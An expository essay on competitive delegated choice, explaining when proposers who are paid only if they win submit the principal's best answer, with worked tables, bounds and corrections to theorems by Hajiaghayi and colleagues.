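# What agents propose when only the winner is paid, and when that is also the principal's best answer

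## The setting: one principal, several proposers, one winner

In delegated choice, a principal needs an answer but cannot search for one herself, so she has to pick from what others choose to show her. In the competitive version, several proposers each have a number of possible answers and submit one. The principal adopts one of the submitted answers, and only the proposer who submitted it gets anything. How much that proposer gets depends on the answer.

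*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) introduces the problem using the example of a grant agency. The agency announces a topic, and each investigator sends in a proposal. Each has several research directions that would fit, some closer to what the agency wants and some closer to the investigator's own interests. The agency funds the proposal it values most, and the losers get nothing. So investigators have a reason to propose something the agency will like, but not to stray too far from their own interests, since the winner has to carry out the project.

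Software can have the same structure. A program sends one question to several language models (systems that generate text), each model produces a few possible answers and submits one, and the program keeps the answer it ranks highest. Whether a model gains more from some of its answers winning than from others depends on how people trained it or set up the scoring. *ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) creates such a difference by crediting a model according to how often it repeats an answer.

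### The model

The *principal* is the party that wants the answer. She selects one submission from n *proposers* and bears the result. Each proposer holds k *candidates*, which are answers it has found and could submit. If the principal adopts a candidate, the *principal's value*, x, is what the answer is worth to her, and the *own payoff*, y, is what it earns its proposer. A proposer that loses earns zero.

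The principal first announces and commits to a *selection rule* for picking a winner or rejecting every proposal. Each proposer then looks at their candidates and privately submits one, and the principal applies the rule. If she rejects every proposal, she and the proposers all get zero.

Take two proposers, A and B, with three candidates each. The numbers are invented.

| Proposer | Candidate | Principal's value (x) | Own payoff (y) |
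|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 9 | 3 |
| A | A2 | 8 | 6 |
| A | A3 | 3 | 10 |
| B | B1 | 7 | 4 |
| B | B2 | 5 | 9 |
| B | B3 | 4 | 4 |

A1 is A's *principal-best candidate*, the one with the highest x among those A holds. B's is B1.

Suppose first that A is the only proposer and the principal will accept whatever it sends. A sends A3, because every candidate is certain to win and A3 gives A the highest payoff. The principal gets 3, although A had a candidate worth 9 to the principal. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) starts from this case, in which an unconstrained agent picks the candidate with the highest y and the principal receives whatever x comes with it.

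How much she loses from this depends on how x and y are related. If they are independent, the proposer's favourite is worth the same to her, on average, as a random draw. For example, if x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the favourite is worth 1/2 to her on average, however many candidates the proposer has. The best of k candidates for her would be worth k/(k+1) on average, or 0.9 when k is 9. If y tends to be high where x is low, she does worse than with a random draw.

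Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, give an example from competition policy. A firm has two possible mergers. Both would raise total welfare, meaning profits plus consumers' gains, but the more profitable one would raise it less. If an authority approves any merger that raises total welfare, the firm will propose only the more profitable one. With a single proposer, the principal can influence what is proposed only by refusing some proposals. In the table, she could announce a *threshold*, a minimum x below which she accepts nothing. A threshold of 8 would get her A2, but it would leave her with nothing whenever A had no candidate with an x of at least 8.

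Suppose B returns and the principal drops the threshold, instead adopting the submission with the highest x. A3 would lose to anything B might send, but A1 and A2 would each beat everything B has. A2 pays A twice as much as A1, so A submits A2 and the principal gets 8. B cannot win with any submission. This outcome is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no proposer gains by deviating alone. (In an approximate equilibrium, a proposer may gain by deviating, but only up to a stated amount.) B's presence has raised the principal's result from 3 to 8, even though B does not win.

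Had the principal seen all six candidates, she would have taken A1, worth 9. Averaging this best value over all the candidates the proposers might hold gives the *first-best*, the expected x of the best candidate held by anyone. Hajiaghayi and colleagues use it as the benchmark for every selection rule they study.

A's reasoning worked because A could see B's half of the table. Under *complete information* like this, proposers see one another's actual candidates. Under *incomplete information*, they know only how many candidates their rivals hold and the distribution those candidates come from. A would then have to guess whether an 8 was enough to win, or whether a 3 might be. Hajiaghayi and colleagues think real grant competitions are closer to the incomplete-information case, since investigators know each other's fields but not the exact topics their rivals have in mind.

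Rules also differ in what the principal needs to know. A *Bayesian rule* uses her knowledge of how candidates are distributed, typically to set a threshold. A *prior-independent rule* uses no such knowledge. The simplest example is "adopt the best submission, whatever it is."

### What the model takes for granted

The principal makes no payment that depends on the answer. Although y differs from one candidate to the next, it comes from adoption itself, such as the merged firm's profit or the chance to work on a problem one cares about, and the principal cannot raise or lower it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg give the example of regulators, who can approve or refuse a company's proposal but cannot pay the company more for a better one. Armstrong and Vickers give another reason for leaving money out, that someone rewarded for one measurable task may neglect the others.

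The proposers have already found their candidates before the principal announces anything. Each proposer's number of candidates, k, and the distribution they are drawn from are fixed, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues suggest reading k as the proposer's effort and the distribution as its skill. Proposers with the same k and the same distribution are *symmetric*. Because the search is already over, the model leaves out the real possibility that a harsh selection rule discourages proposers from searching. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, where an agent's effort determines how fast projects turn up, the principal may do best to approve some projects that harm her, to keep the agent looking.

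The principal can judge x once an answer is submitted, but she doesn't see the candidates that were not submitted. She doesn't need to be certain of the outcome, because x can be an expected value, provided she and the proposer have the same information about the submission at that point. She also doesn't need to know y if her rule depends only on x. The proposers know how she values answers. Of all these assumptions, the principal's ability to judge x applies least well to language models, where the judge may be another model ranking answers to a question it could not have solved.

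Finally, a proposer can withhold a good answer but cannot submit one it has not found. Kleinberg and Kleinberg enforce this restriction with a penalty. If the procedure selects a solution the agent never found, the principal adopts nothing and the agent's payoff is −1. Hajiaghayi and colleagues restrict the winner to candidates that some proposer has.

### Where the model comes from

Bengt Holmström began the theory of delegation without payment in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in work he published in 1984. His principal lets an agent choose a number, such as the size of a budget, from a range she permits. Every number is feasible, but only the agent knows the state of the world, which determines how good each number is. Holmström showed, under some regularity conditions, that she should give more leeway to an agent whose preferences are closer to her own. In *A Model of Delegated Project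 Choice* (2010), the published version of their working paper, Armstrong and Vickers instead assumed that the principal can verify the project the agent picks but does not know which others were available. They looked for the best set of projects to permit, and also covered agents who must work to find a project and principals who can pay for a desirable one. Kleinberg and Kleinberg used nearly the same model to study how much the principal loses by delegating, and found that a simple threshold can always secure at least half the first-best.

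All of that work concerns a single agent. Hajiaghayi and colleagues studied several competing agents and found that competition can sometimes make up for knowledge the principal lacks. Shin, one of those three researchers, explains why in the doctoral dissertation *Algorithmic Delegation* (2026). When agents benefit only if the principal selects their option, each has a reason to propose a stronger one, and the principal may not need to learn the distributions first. Zhu and colleagues applied the framework to language models in 2026.

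### Why one submission each

Instead of one candidate, the principal could ask each proposer for two, a full list, or a summary such as the average quality of everything it found. With a single proposer, none of this helps her, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg have a short proof. Given any procedure and the agent's best way of playing it, the principal can list every answer she could end up adopting. She can then publish this list in place of the procedure. The agent submits one answer, and she accepts it if it is on the list. The agent can still submit the answer she would have adopted before. It gains nothing by submitting another listed answer that it holds, because it could have steered the old procedure to that answer too and preferred not to.

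Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove a counterpart for several proposers. Each proposer gets its own list of acceptable answers and submits at most one candidate. The principal discards anything off the list and adopts the candidate with the highest x among the rest, breaking ties by a rule announced in advance. They show that for any equilibrium of any other procedure, some single-proposal rule gives her at least as high an x in every equilibrium of that rule, whatever candidates the proposers hold. As before, the lists consist of the answers she could have adopted under the procedure being replaced. If a different proposer won under the new rule with a lower x, the proposer holding the old winning candidate could submit it and win, so this would not be an equilibrium. If the same proposer wins with a different candidate, they argue that the new candidate cannot be worth more to that proposer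 than the old one was, and so must be at least as good for the principal.

That last step relies on an assumption the three call Pareto-optimal play. Under this assumption, a proposer never submits a candidate if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal and strictly better for one of them. In the table, B would never submit B3, because B1 gives B the same payoff and is worth more to the principal.

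The theorem's proof relies on complete information, because proposers in it switch candidates when they can see that the switch would win. An appendix to the paper also describes the reduction as a result for that setting. Under incomplete information, a proposer allowed two submissions might pair a bold one with a safe one, and the theorem does not establish whether the principal would gain from that.

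The theorem also has a gap under complete information, because its proof assumes that a proposer with a candidate the principal prefers could have won under the old procedure by submitting it. Not every procedure works that way. If three proposers can all see every candidate, the principal can ask each of them for the full list and adopt the best candidate on a list that at least two of them submit. No proposer can change the result by lying alone, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and it gives her the first-best. A single-proposal rule would often fall short of that, as it did with A2. The scheme is fragile, because all three telling the same lie is also an equilibrium. Still, it is safest to apply the theorem only to procedures in which the principal takes the best acceptable answer anyone shows her. Among those, limiting each proposer to one submission leaves her no worse off.

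### Two ways to end up with the wrong answer

A submitted A2 instead of A1 because A2 paid more, so the principal missed her favourite even though she judged perfectly. If every y in the table were 5, this problem would go away because A would care only about winning. A higher x can never hurt A's chances, so A1 would be as good a submission as any, and the safest if A is unsure what B holds. An *alignment event* occurs when the candidate that maximises a proposer's expected payoff is also its principal-best candidate. Equal payoffs produce one whenever a higher x means a better chance of winning.

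The other way keeps the payoffs equal but makes the judging flawed. Say the grant agency's reviewers reward polished writing, and A3 is the most polished of A's three proposals. A sends A3, although it has no preference among the three projects. Better reviewing would fix this, but more rivals would not, since each of them would also try to win on polish.

The two cases look the same to the principal because in both she receives a mediocre proposal while a better one goes unsubmitted. But they need different remedies, and both can occur in the same competition. The standard model rules out the second case by assuming that the principal judges x correctly and selects on it, so any shortfall in the model comes from differences in y.

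## How a proposer weighs the chance of winning against its own payoff

Under incomplete information, a proposer must estimate its chance of winning before deciding what to submit. Hajiaghayi and colleagues work out a simple version. The proposers are symmetric, with k candidates each. Every candidate's x (its value to the principal) and y (its payoff to the proposer) are independent random draws, uniform between 0 and 1. The principal sets no threshold and adopts the submission with the highest x.

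### The calculation

Suppose a proposer expects all its rivals to submit their principal-best candidates. If it submits a candidate worth x, it wins only when every candidate that any rival holds is worth less than x. Because the values are uniform between 0 and 1, a single rival candidate falls short of x with probability x. A submission worth 0.9, for instance, beats a randomly drawn candidate nine times in ten. The n − 1 rivals hold k(n − 1) candidates between them, all independent draws, so the chance of beating every one of them is x^(k(n−1)). The proposer's expected payoff is therefore

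x^(k(n−1)) · y

and its best submission is the candidate that makes this product largest.

Suppose k = 5 and a proposer's two strongest candidates are A, with x = 0.95 and y = 0.3, and B, with x = 0.90 and y = 0.8. (The letters now stand for candidates, not proposers.) A is the best candidate for the principal, but B gives the proposer a much higher payoff if it wins.

| Proposers (n) | Rival candidates | Chance that A wins | Expected payoff from A | Chance that B wins | Expected payoff from B |
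|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.774 | 0.232 | 0.590 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.463 | 0.139 | 0.206 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.358 | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.099 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

The better submission changes from B to A when the number of proposers rises from four to five, even though the two candidates stay the same. B's payoff from winning is always 8/3 times A's, but the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's grows by about 5.6% with each extra rival candidate, because 0.95/0.90 is about 1.056. That ratio first exceeds 8/3 at the nineteenth rival candidate.

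Suppose the same proposer also holds a personal favourite with x = 0.6 and y = 0.95. Against three rivals, this candidate would win about once in 2,000 tries, so it isn't worth submitting. Competition quickly rules out candidates that are poor for the principal, even when y is high. A proposer might still pass over its principal-best candidate for one that is almost as good for the principal. With 20 rival candidates, a submission with 1% lower x has an 18% lower chance of winning, so its y must be at least 22% higher to be worth it.

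These results depend on what the proposer believes about its rivals. Suppose it expects them to submit whatever pays them most. Since y is independent of x, a rival's favourite is worth the same to the principal as a random draw, and a submission worth x beats n − 1 of these with probability x^(n−1). With five proposers, the exponent falls from 20 to 4. The proposer's expected payoff is then 0.525 from B and 0.244 from A, so B is again the better choice. A proposer that expects selfish rivals can therefore give more weight to its own payoff, but it still maximises x^4 · y rather than y alone.

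### How often the two goals coincide

In this setting, the alignment event occurs when the candidate with the highest x^(k(n−1)) · y also has the highest x. The proposer in the example is aligned when n is 5 and misaligned when n is 4. The definition assumes that rivals submit their principal-best candidates, so an aligned proposer is one that would want to do the same if everyone else did.

Theorem 6.7 of Hajiaghayi and colleagues relies on a lower bound, exp(−n²/(2(n−1)²)), for the probability that all n proposers are aligned. The bound is 0.135 for two proposers, 0.458 for five and 0.539 for ten, and it approaches 1/√e, about 0.607, as n grows. When all proposers are aligned and submit accordingly, the principal receives the best candidate that any of them holds.

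The proof starts with a single proposer, ranks its candidates by x, and considers the probability that the proposer prefers each lower candidate to the principal-best one. This probability is below 1/(2n) for the runner-up, below 1/(2n²) for the third-best, and so on, so the runner-up accounts for nearly all the chance that the proposer prefers a lower candidate. The proof then multiplies the probabilities that the proposer does not prefer each lower candidate. Because proposers' candidates are independent of one another's, it raises the result for one proposer to the power n.

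One step in this proof needs a small correction. For given values of x, the proof treats the principal-best candidate's comparisons with the lower candidates as independent, but they all involve that candidate's y. If that y is high, the candidate is likely to win all the comparisons. The true probability of alignment is therefore higher than the product in the proof, so an equality there should be an inequality. The theorem still holds because it gives only a lower bound.

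The three researchers also ran a simulation to test how close the bound is to the true probability. They used eight values of n from 5 to 400 and five values of k from 10 to 1,000. For each combination, they drew candidates for all the proposers 30,000 times and counted how often everyone was aligned, then repeated this 60 times to measure the variation. The frequency moved towards the bound as n grew, and they describe the bound as almost tight. The simulation checks the mathematics of the alignment event but isn't evidence of what real proposers would do, because the program only checked which candidate had the highest x and which had the highest expected payoff.

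### Where the 0.607 comes from

A shorter argument leads to the same limit. It is not from Hajiaghayi and colleagues' paper but is worked out afresh from their assumptions.

Write m for the number of rival candidates, k(n − 1). Maximising x^m · y is the same as minimising

m · (−ln x) + (−ln y)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity −ln x measures how far a candidate falls short of perfect. It is zero when x is 1 and grows as x falls. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln x has an exponential distribution with mean 1. This is the distribution of waiting times for something that happens at a constant rate, like radioactive decay, and it has no memory, so the time already spent waiting makes no difference to how much longer the wait will be.

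The principal-best candidate has the smallest shortfall. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, every other candidate's shortfall exceeds the smallest by an amount g that is again exponential with mean 1 and does not depend on how good the best candidate is.

Each of the other candidates has a probability of 1/2 of paying the proposer more than the principal-best candidate does. If it does pay more, its advantage in −ln y is also exponential with mean 1, so the advantage exceeds m · g with probability e^(−mg). Averaging this probability over g gives 1/(m + 1), so the chance that this candidate is the more attractive submission is 1/(2(m + 1)).

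A proposer has k − 1 such alternatives. The chance that at least one of them tempts it is at most the sum of the separate chances, (k − 1)/(2(k(n−1) + 1)), which is always less than 1/(2(n − 1)). With five proposers, each is misaligned less than one time in eight.

Adding proposers makes each one less likely to be misaligned, but it also adds more proposers who might be. When n and k are both large, each of the n proposers is misaligned with probability about 1/(2n), so the expected number of misaligned proposers is about 1/2, however many take part. If proposers are misaligned independently of one another, the chance that none is misaligned is then about e^(−1/2), or 0.607.

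The limit for a fixed k is slightly higher, at e^(−(k−1)/(2k)), which is 0.638 when k is 10. The published bound is therefore nearly exact only when both n and k are large. An exact calculation for k = 5 shows that it can be far too low when n is small.

| Proposers (n) | Published lower bound, all aligned | Exact probability, all aligned | Exact probability, one given proposer aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
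| 2 | 0.135 | 0.577 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.616 | 0.851 |
| 5 | 0.458 | 0.640 | 0.915 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.656 | 0.959 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.669 | 0.996 |

The exact values, again not from the paper, can be checked as follows. Let s be a proposer's own payoff from whichever of its candidates is best for the principal. Given s, the proposer prefers to propose that candidate over any one alternative with probability (m · s^(1/m) − s)/(m − 1), and the alternatives are independent once s is fixed. Raising this probability to the power k − 1 and averaging over s from 0 to 1 gives the last column. Raising the last column to the power n gives the one before it.

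Giving each proposer more candidates slightly lowers the chance that it is aligned. With five proposers, that chance is 0.944 when each has k = 2 candidates, 0.915 when k is 5 and about 0.896 when k is very large. A larger k means more rival candidates to beat, which favors alignment, but also more alternatives close to the proposer's best one, which works against it. The second effect is slightly stronger.

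The principal also doesn't need the joint event, because she gets the first-best answer whenever the proposer who holds it submits it. Whether a proposer is aligned depends on its payoffs and on how far its other candidates fall below its best one. Neither depends on how good the best one is, so the proposer with the overall best candidate is no more likely to be misaligned than any other. If all the proposers act on the calculation above, the principal gets the first-best answer with at least the probability in the last column. For five proposers with five candidates each, that probability is 91.5%, compared with 64% for the joint event, and it approaches certainty as proposers are added.

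When the principal misses the best answer, she usually gets one almost as good, because a candidate much worse than the best one has almost no chance of winning, so no proposer wants to propose it. By the same exponential argument, her average loss is below (k − 1)/(2(m + 1)(m + 2)). For five proposers with five candidates each, this bound is 0.0043, while the best of all 25 candidates is worth 0.962 on average.

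The alignment probabilities would be the same if x had any continuous distribution instead of a uniform one. A proposer can replace x with the share of candidates worth less than x, and that share is always uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The principal's average loss would change, because it depends on the actual values.

The distribution of y matters because a proposer's temptation depends on the ratio between two payoffs. If y were uniform between 1/2 and 1, no candidate could be worth more than twice as much to the proposer as another, and the limiting probability that everyone is aligned would rise from 0.607 to about 0.89. Independence also matters. If the candidates a proposer values most tend to be the ones the principal likes least, misalignment can become typical.

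### What the theorem asks proposers to give up

The alignment event describes proposers' incentives only in favourable cases. To handle the others, Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove an approximate equilibrium instead of an exact one. If every proposer always submits its principal-best candidate, the principal gets the first-best, and by Theorem 6.7 no proposer could gain more than 1 − exp(−n²/(2(n−1)²)) by switching to another strategy. This bound tends to 0.39 as n grows. They interpret this to mean that the principal can have the best possible outcome if the agents are willing to sacrifice a constant portion of their utility.

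However, the 0.39 is an absolute amount, not a fraction, and it is more than a proposer can expect to earn. A proposer maximizes its chance of winning by submitting its principal-best candidate. If everyone does that, each wins with probability 1/n by symmetry. Since no candidate is worth more than 1 to a proposer, no strategy can then earn it more than 1/n on average before it has seen its candidates. With ten proposers that is at most 0.1, while the theorem's tolerance is 0.46, so even a proposer that submitted nothing would lose less than the theorem allows.

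So if a proposer's rivals all submit their principal-best candidates, the tolerance alone rules out none of the proposer's strategies, not even submitting the candidate the principal likes least. The informative part of the proof is the probability of alignment. Zhu and colleagues use twice the same tolerance in their guarantee for language models.

The tolerance is so large because the proof overestimates how much a proposer can gain by deviating, in two ways. It counts every case in which any proposer is misaligned, although a proposer gains from deviating only when it is misaligned itself. It also assumes that deviating could gain the full payoff of 1 in all those cases, but the proposer will probably lose no matter what it submits, and if it does win, the alternative candidate may give it only a slightly higher payoff.

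Taking these points into account gives a much smaller figure. This derivation, too, is not in the paper.

If every proposer submits whichever of its candidates is best for the principal, each wins with probability 1/n. A winning candidate gives its proposer an average payoff of 1/2, because y is independent of x, so each proposer's expected payoff is 1/(2n).

Let r be the x of one alternative candidate divided by the x of the principal-best candidate. From the exponential argument, r is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of how good the best candidate is. Let y be what the principal-best candidate pays the proposer and y′ what the alternative pays. Submitting the alternative multiplies the chance of winning by r^m, so the proposer gains from it only if r^m · y′ is greater than y. The gain is (r^m · y′ − y) multiplied by the principal-best candidate's chance of winning.

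We call w = r^m · y′ the alternative's adjusted payoff. Because y is uniform between 0 and 1, w exceeds y by an average of w²/2, counting cases where it doesn't as zero. Since r^(2m) averages 1/(2m + 1) and y′² averages 1/3, w²/2 averages 1/(6(2m + 1)).

There are k − 1 alternatives, and the best of them can add no more than all of them together. The average chance of winning with the principal-best candidate is 1/n. The expected gain from the best possible deviation is therefore at most

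(k − 1)/(6n(2m + 1))

Dividing by the expected payoff of 1/(2n) leaves (k − 1)/(3(2m + 1)), which is always less than 1/(6(n − 1)).

| Proposers (n) | Tolerance in Theorem 6.7 | Expected payoff if all submit principal-best candidates | Upper limit on the gain from deviating | Same limit as a share of expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.250 | 0.0417 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.167 | 0.0139 | 8.3% |
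| 5 | 0.542 | 0.100 | 0.0042 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.461 | 0.050 | 0.0009 | 1.9% |

With five proposers and five candidates each, the best possible strategy raises a proposer's expected payoff from 0.100 to 0.103, a gain of about 3.1%. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds much more closely than its stated tolerance requires. With five or more proposers and independent payoffs, a proposer who always submits their principal-best candidate gives up very little on average, provided the others do the same.

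"On average" matters here because the definition of approximate equilibrium that Hajiaghayi and colleagues use compares expected payoffs before a proposer sees its candidates, but the proposer chooses afterwards. The proposer holding A and B against three rivals knows that it is in one of the unusual cases, and that submitting A would give up about 16% of what it could expect from B. A proposer might well agree in advance to a policy that lowers its payoff by a few per cent over many competitions, and still be reluctant to follow it in such a case. The average is a good reason to submit A only if something holds the proposer to the policy, such as a reputation to protect or a built-in rule.

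Hajiaghayi and colleagues think it would be reasonable for proposers to follow a recommendation to submit what the principal likes best, even if this lowers their payoff somewhat, because finding the best response can be complicated or even computationally intractable. A proposer has to consider every set of candidates its rivals might hold. This argument makes sense when the distributions are unfamiliar or the rivals' strategies are complex, but it is less persuasive in the theorem's setting, where the proposer only has to compare k products.

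They also prove a result that does not rely on tolerance. A mediator sees all the proposers' candidates and privately recommends to each proposer what to submit. When all the proposers are aligned, the mediator recommends the principal-best candidates. Otherwise, it recommends that they play some other equilibrium. No proposer gains by disobeying, and the principal receives on average at least exp(−n²/(2(n−1)²)) of the first-best, a fraction that tends to 0.607 as n grows.

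The proof has a gap in the second case. It uses an equilibrium of the original game, but proposers who receive the second kind of recommendation learn that somebody is misaligned, which could change what they want to do. The proof should use an equilibrium of the game in which they know this. The mediator is also odd in practice, because someone who could see every candidate could simply tell the principal which was best.

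What self-interested proposers would do without a mediator remains unsettled. The calculation in this setting assumes that rivals submit their principal-best candidates. If all proposers act on this calculation, a few will submit something else, making the assumption slightly wrong. Everyone's chance of winning with a given x is then a little higher than they thought, which changes the next calculation, and so on. Departures are rare and small at the first step, so they probably stay small when n is 5 or more, but this is a guess. Hajiaghayi and colleagues list analyzing exact equilibria among the major open problems.

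In follow-up work, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) improve the Bayesian rules for this setting, so their work does not settle the question for a principal without a threshold. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, Bechtel and Dughmi (2025) attribute most of the benefit of additional agents to something other than direct competition.

### The comparison with bid shading

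A proposer can submit something that pays it more but is less likely to win. Hajiaghayi and colleagues see a resemblance to bid shading in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Bidders would gain nothing by winning if they bid exactly what the item is worth to them, so they bid less, accepting a smaller chance of winning in return for a larger profit.

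The mathematics is similar too. Suppose each bidder's value for the item, v, is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the n − 1 rivals all bid the same fixed fraction of their values, the chance of winning with a bid b is proportional to b^(n−1), for bids up to the highest a rival could make. The profit from winning is v − b, so the bidder maximises b^(n−1) · (v − b), and the best bid is v(n − 1)/n. With two bidders, each bids half of v, and with five, each bids 80% of v.

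With x in place of b and y in place of v − b, this has the same form as the proposer's problem. But a bidder differs from a proposer in that they can always bid slightly less, and lowering the bid always raises their profit from winning by the same amount, so any gain to the seller is a loss to the bidder. Every bidder with a positive value therefore shades, however many rivals there are.

A proposer has only k candidates to choose from, and when x and y are independent, the one the principal likes best may also pay the proposer well. The next-best candidate may pay less, or may be so much worse for the principal that it would hardly ever win. With five proposers holding five candidates each, a proposer that expects the others to submit their principal-best candidates submits its own 91.5% of the time. In an auction with five bidders, every bidder bids 20% below its value.

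The restriction to k candidates also makes the equilibrium harder to find. In the auction, a bidder's strategy is a formula that turns a value into a bid, and standard methods can solve for the formula that all bidders use in equilibrium. Hajiaghayi and colleagues point out that these methods do not apply to proposers, because what a proposer can submit depends on which candidates it drew.

Bidders in some auctions have a second reason to bid less than they think the item is worth. When nobody is sure of its value, as with drilling rights, the winner tends to be the person who overestimated it most, so careful bidders lower their bids. This reason doesn't apply to proposers in the model, because they know their own payoff from each of their candidates.

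A bidder who could see the other bids would offer just enough to beat the highest, or drop out if that was more than the item was worth. A proposer would also behave differently if it knew its rivals' candidates. Hajiaghayi and colleagues give the lack of this information as one reason proposers hold back their principal-best candidates. A proposer that submits its principal-best candidate may find that its rivals had nothing good, and that a candidate it preferred could have won.

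## What changes when proposers can see their rivals' candidates

When proposers can see one another's candidates, they don't have to estimate their chances of winning. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that with this complete information, competition guarantees the principal a minimum payoff, however the proposers' payoffs relate to her values.

### The runner-up's best candidate sets the minimum

The leader is the proposer whose principal-best candidate has the highest x, and the runner-up is the one whose principal-best candidate ranks second. Theorem 5.1 states that, without a threshold, the principal gets at least the x of the runner-up's principal-best candidate in every equilibrium.

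Take a leader with three candidates.

| Leader's candidate | Principal's value (x) | Own payoff (y) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.60 | 1.0 |

If the runner-up's best candidate is worth 0.80, the leader can win safely with either of its first two candidates. It submits the second, which gives it a higher payoff, and the principal gets 0.85. If the runner-up's best candidate is worth 0.90, only the leader's first candidate is safe, so the leader has to submit that one. Its payoff is then 0.2, and the principal gets 0.95.

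The leader would rather win with its third candidate, worth 0.60. But a runner-up with a candidate worth 0.80 would then earn nothing, and it could win by submitting that candidate instead. A win at 0.60 is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is any win by a submission worth less than a candidate some loser holds. This argument relies on the paper's assumption that an agent gets a positive payoff when any of its candidates wins. A runner-up that gained nothing from winning with its best candidate would have no reason to switch.

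The theorem also covers proposers who choose at random among several candidates. The proof first shows that only one proposer can earn anything in equilibrium. If two or more did, one of them would sometimes submit a candidate worse than any the others ever submit. That candidate would always lose, so the proposer would do better to stop submitting it, which can't be true in equilibrium. Since only one proposer earns anything, none of the others can have a candidate that would win, so everything the winner submits must be at least as good for the principal as the others' best candidate.

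In one equilibrium, every loser submits the candidate that is best for the principal, and the leader submits whichever candidate pays it most among those that beat them all. The losers cannot gain by changing their submissions, but they also gain nothing by submitting their best, so the equilibrium is fragile. If preparing a submission takes even a little effort, an agent sure to lose would rather stay out. The leader could then submit its third candidate, and the runner-up would regret staying out. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so the two would have to randomise, and the principal would sometimes get only 0.60.

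### How large the gap is

The guarantee is worth more when the runner-up is close behind the leader. If the proposers are symmetric and x is uniform between 0 and 1, the runner-up's best candidate is worth less than the leader's by an average of

nk / ((nk + 1)(k(n−1) + 1))

When all nk candidates are ranked by x, neighbours are 1/(nk + 1) apart on average, and the top candidate is the leader's. Each of the leader's other k − 1 candidates also beats all k(n−1) rival candidates with probability 1/(k(n−1) + 1), because it and the rival candidates are all equally likely to be the best among them. The runner-up's best is therefore 1 + (k−1)/(k(n−1) + 1) places below the top on average. Multiplying this by the average distance between neighbours gives the formula.

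With five candidates each, the gap is 0.152 for two proposers and 0.046 for five. The principal loses less than this gap because the leader has to beat the runner-up's best candidate. Her loss is largest when y falls as x rises, because the leader then submits its lowest winning candidate, which is one place above the runner-up's best. If x and y are independent, the leader is equally likely to submit any of its winning candidates, and the average loss is half as large. These two losses are not in the paper but follow from the same count of places.

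| Proposers (n), with k = 5 | Average x of the best candidate | Average gap to the runner-up's best | Loss if y falls as x rises | Loss if x and y are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.152 | 0.061 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.085 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

When x and y are independent, seeing the rivals' candidates makes little difference to the principal. With five proposers, the leader submits its principal-best candidate 91.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the proposers in the previous section, who had to estimate their chances. Complete information has the advantage of keeping the principal's loss small even when the proposers want the opposite of what she wants.

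For symmetric proposers, Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove three bounds on the gap under other distributions of x. If we assume only that x lies between 0 and some maximum L, the gap is at most L(1 − 1/n)^(n−1) (Theorem 5.11), which is half of L for two proposers and falls towards 0.37L as n grows. The gap reaches this bound when x is either 0 or L and each proposer has a 1/n chance of holding at least one candidate worth L. In that case, often exactly one proposer has a candidate worth L, and the runner-up's best is worth 0.

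Theorem 5.15 also assumes that the hazard rate, which is the density at x divided by the probability of a value above x, does not fall as x rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions meet this condition, but distributions with heavier upper tails, in which a few candidates are far better than the rest, do not. *Expected difference of order statistics in terms of hazard rate* (Tsirelson, 2019) gives a short proof that an increasing hazard rate makes the expected gap between the best and second-best of n draws shrink as n grows. The proof of Theorem 5.15 uses a similar result to replace the gap for n proposers with the gap for two, which is at least as large. It then bounds the gap for two by √(4V/3), where V is the variance of a single proposer's best x. The bound does not improve as proposers join, because it always uses the gap for two.

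Theorem 5.18 multiplies the previous bound by 3/(n + 1). It assumes that the density never falls as x rises, so higher values are at least as common as lower ones. The uniform distribution just meets this condition, but the condition is strong because it excludes any task in which excellent answers are rarer than mediocre ones.

| What the bound assumes about x, from 0 to 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
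|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (Theorem 5.11) | 0.500 | 0.410 | 0.387 |
| Hazard rate does not fall (Theorem 5.15, applied to uniform x, k = 5) | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Density does not fall (Theorem 5.18, applied to uniform x, k = 5) | 0.163 | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| Exact gap for uniform x, k = 5 | 0.152 | 0.046 | 0.021 |

All three theorems use the gap to bound the principal's loss, but the general case has a simpler and tighter bound that the paper does not give. If a rival holds the second-best candidate overall, the leader can win only with its best one, and the principal loses nothing. With symmetric proposers and a continuous distribution of x, the leader holds both of the top two candidates with probability (k−1)/(nk−1), which is always less than 1/n. The principal therefore gets the first-best answer with probability above 1 − 1/n, whatever the distribution's shape or the proposers'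 payoffs, and her average loss is below L/n. For ten proposers, this bound is 0.1L, compared with 0.387L from Theorem 5.11.

### Why ties matter

The runner-up's guarantee can fail if the principal settles ties at random. Suppose two proposers each have a good answer, with x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, and a poor one, with x = 0.5 and y = 0.9. If both submit the poor answer and the principal tosses a coin, each expects 0.45. A proposer who switched to the good answer would certainly win but would get only 0.1, so neither switches. The principal gets 0.5, although the runner-up's best candidate is worth 0.9.

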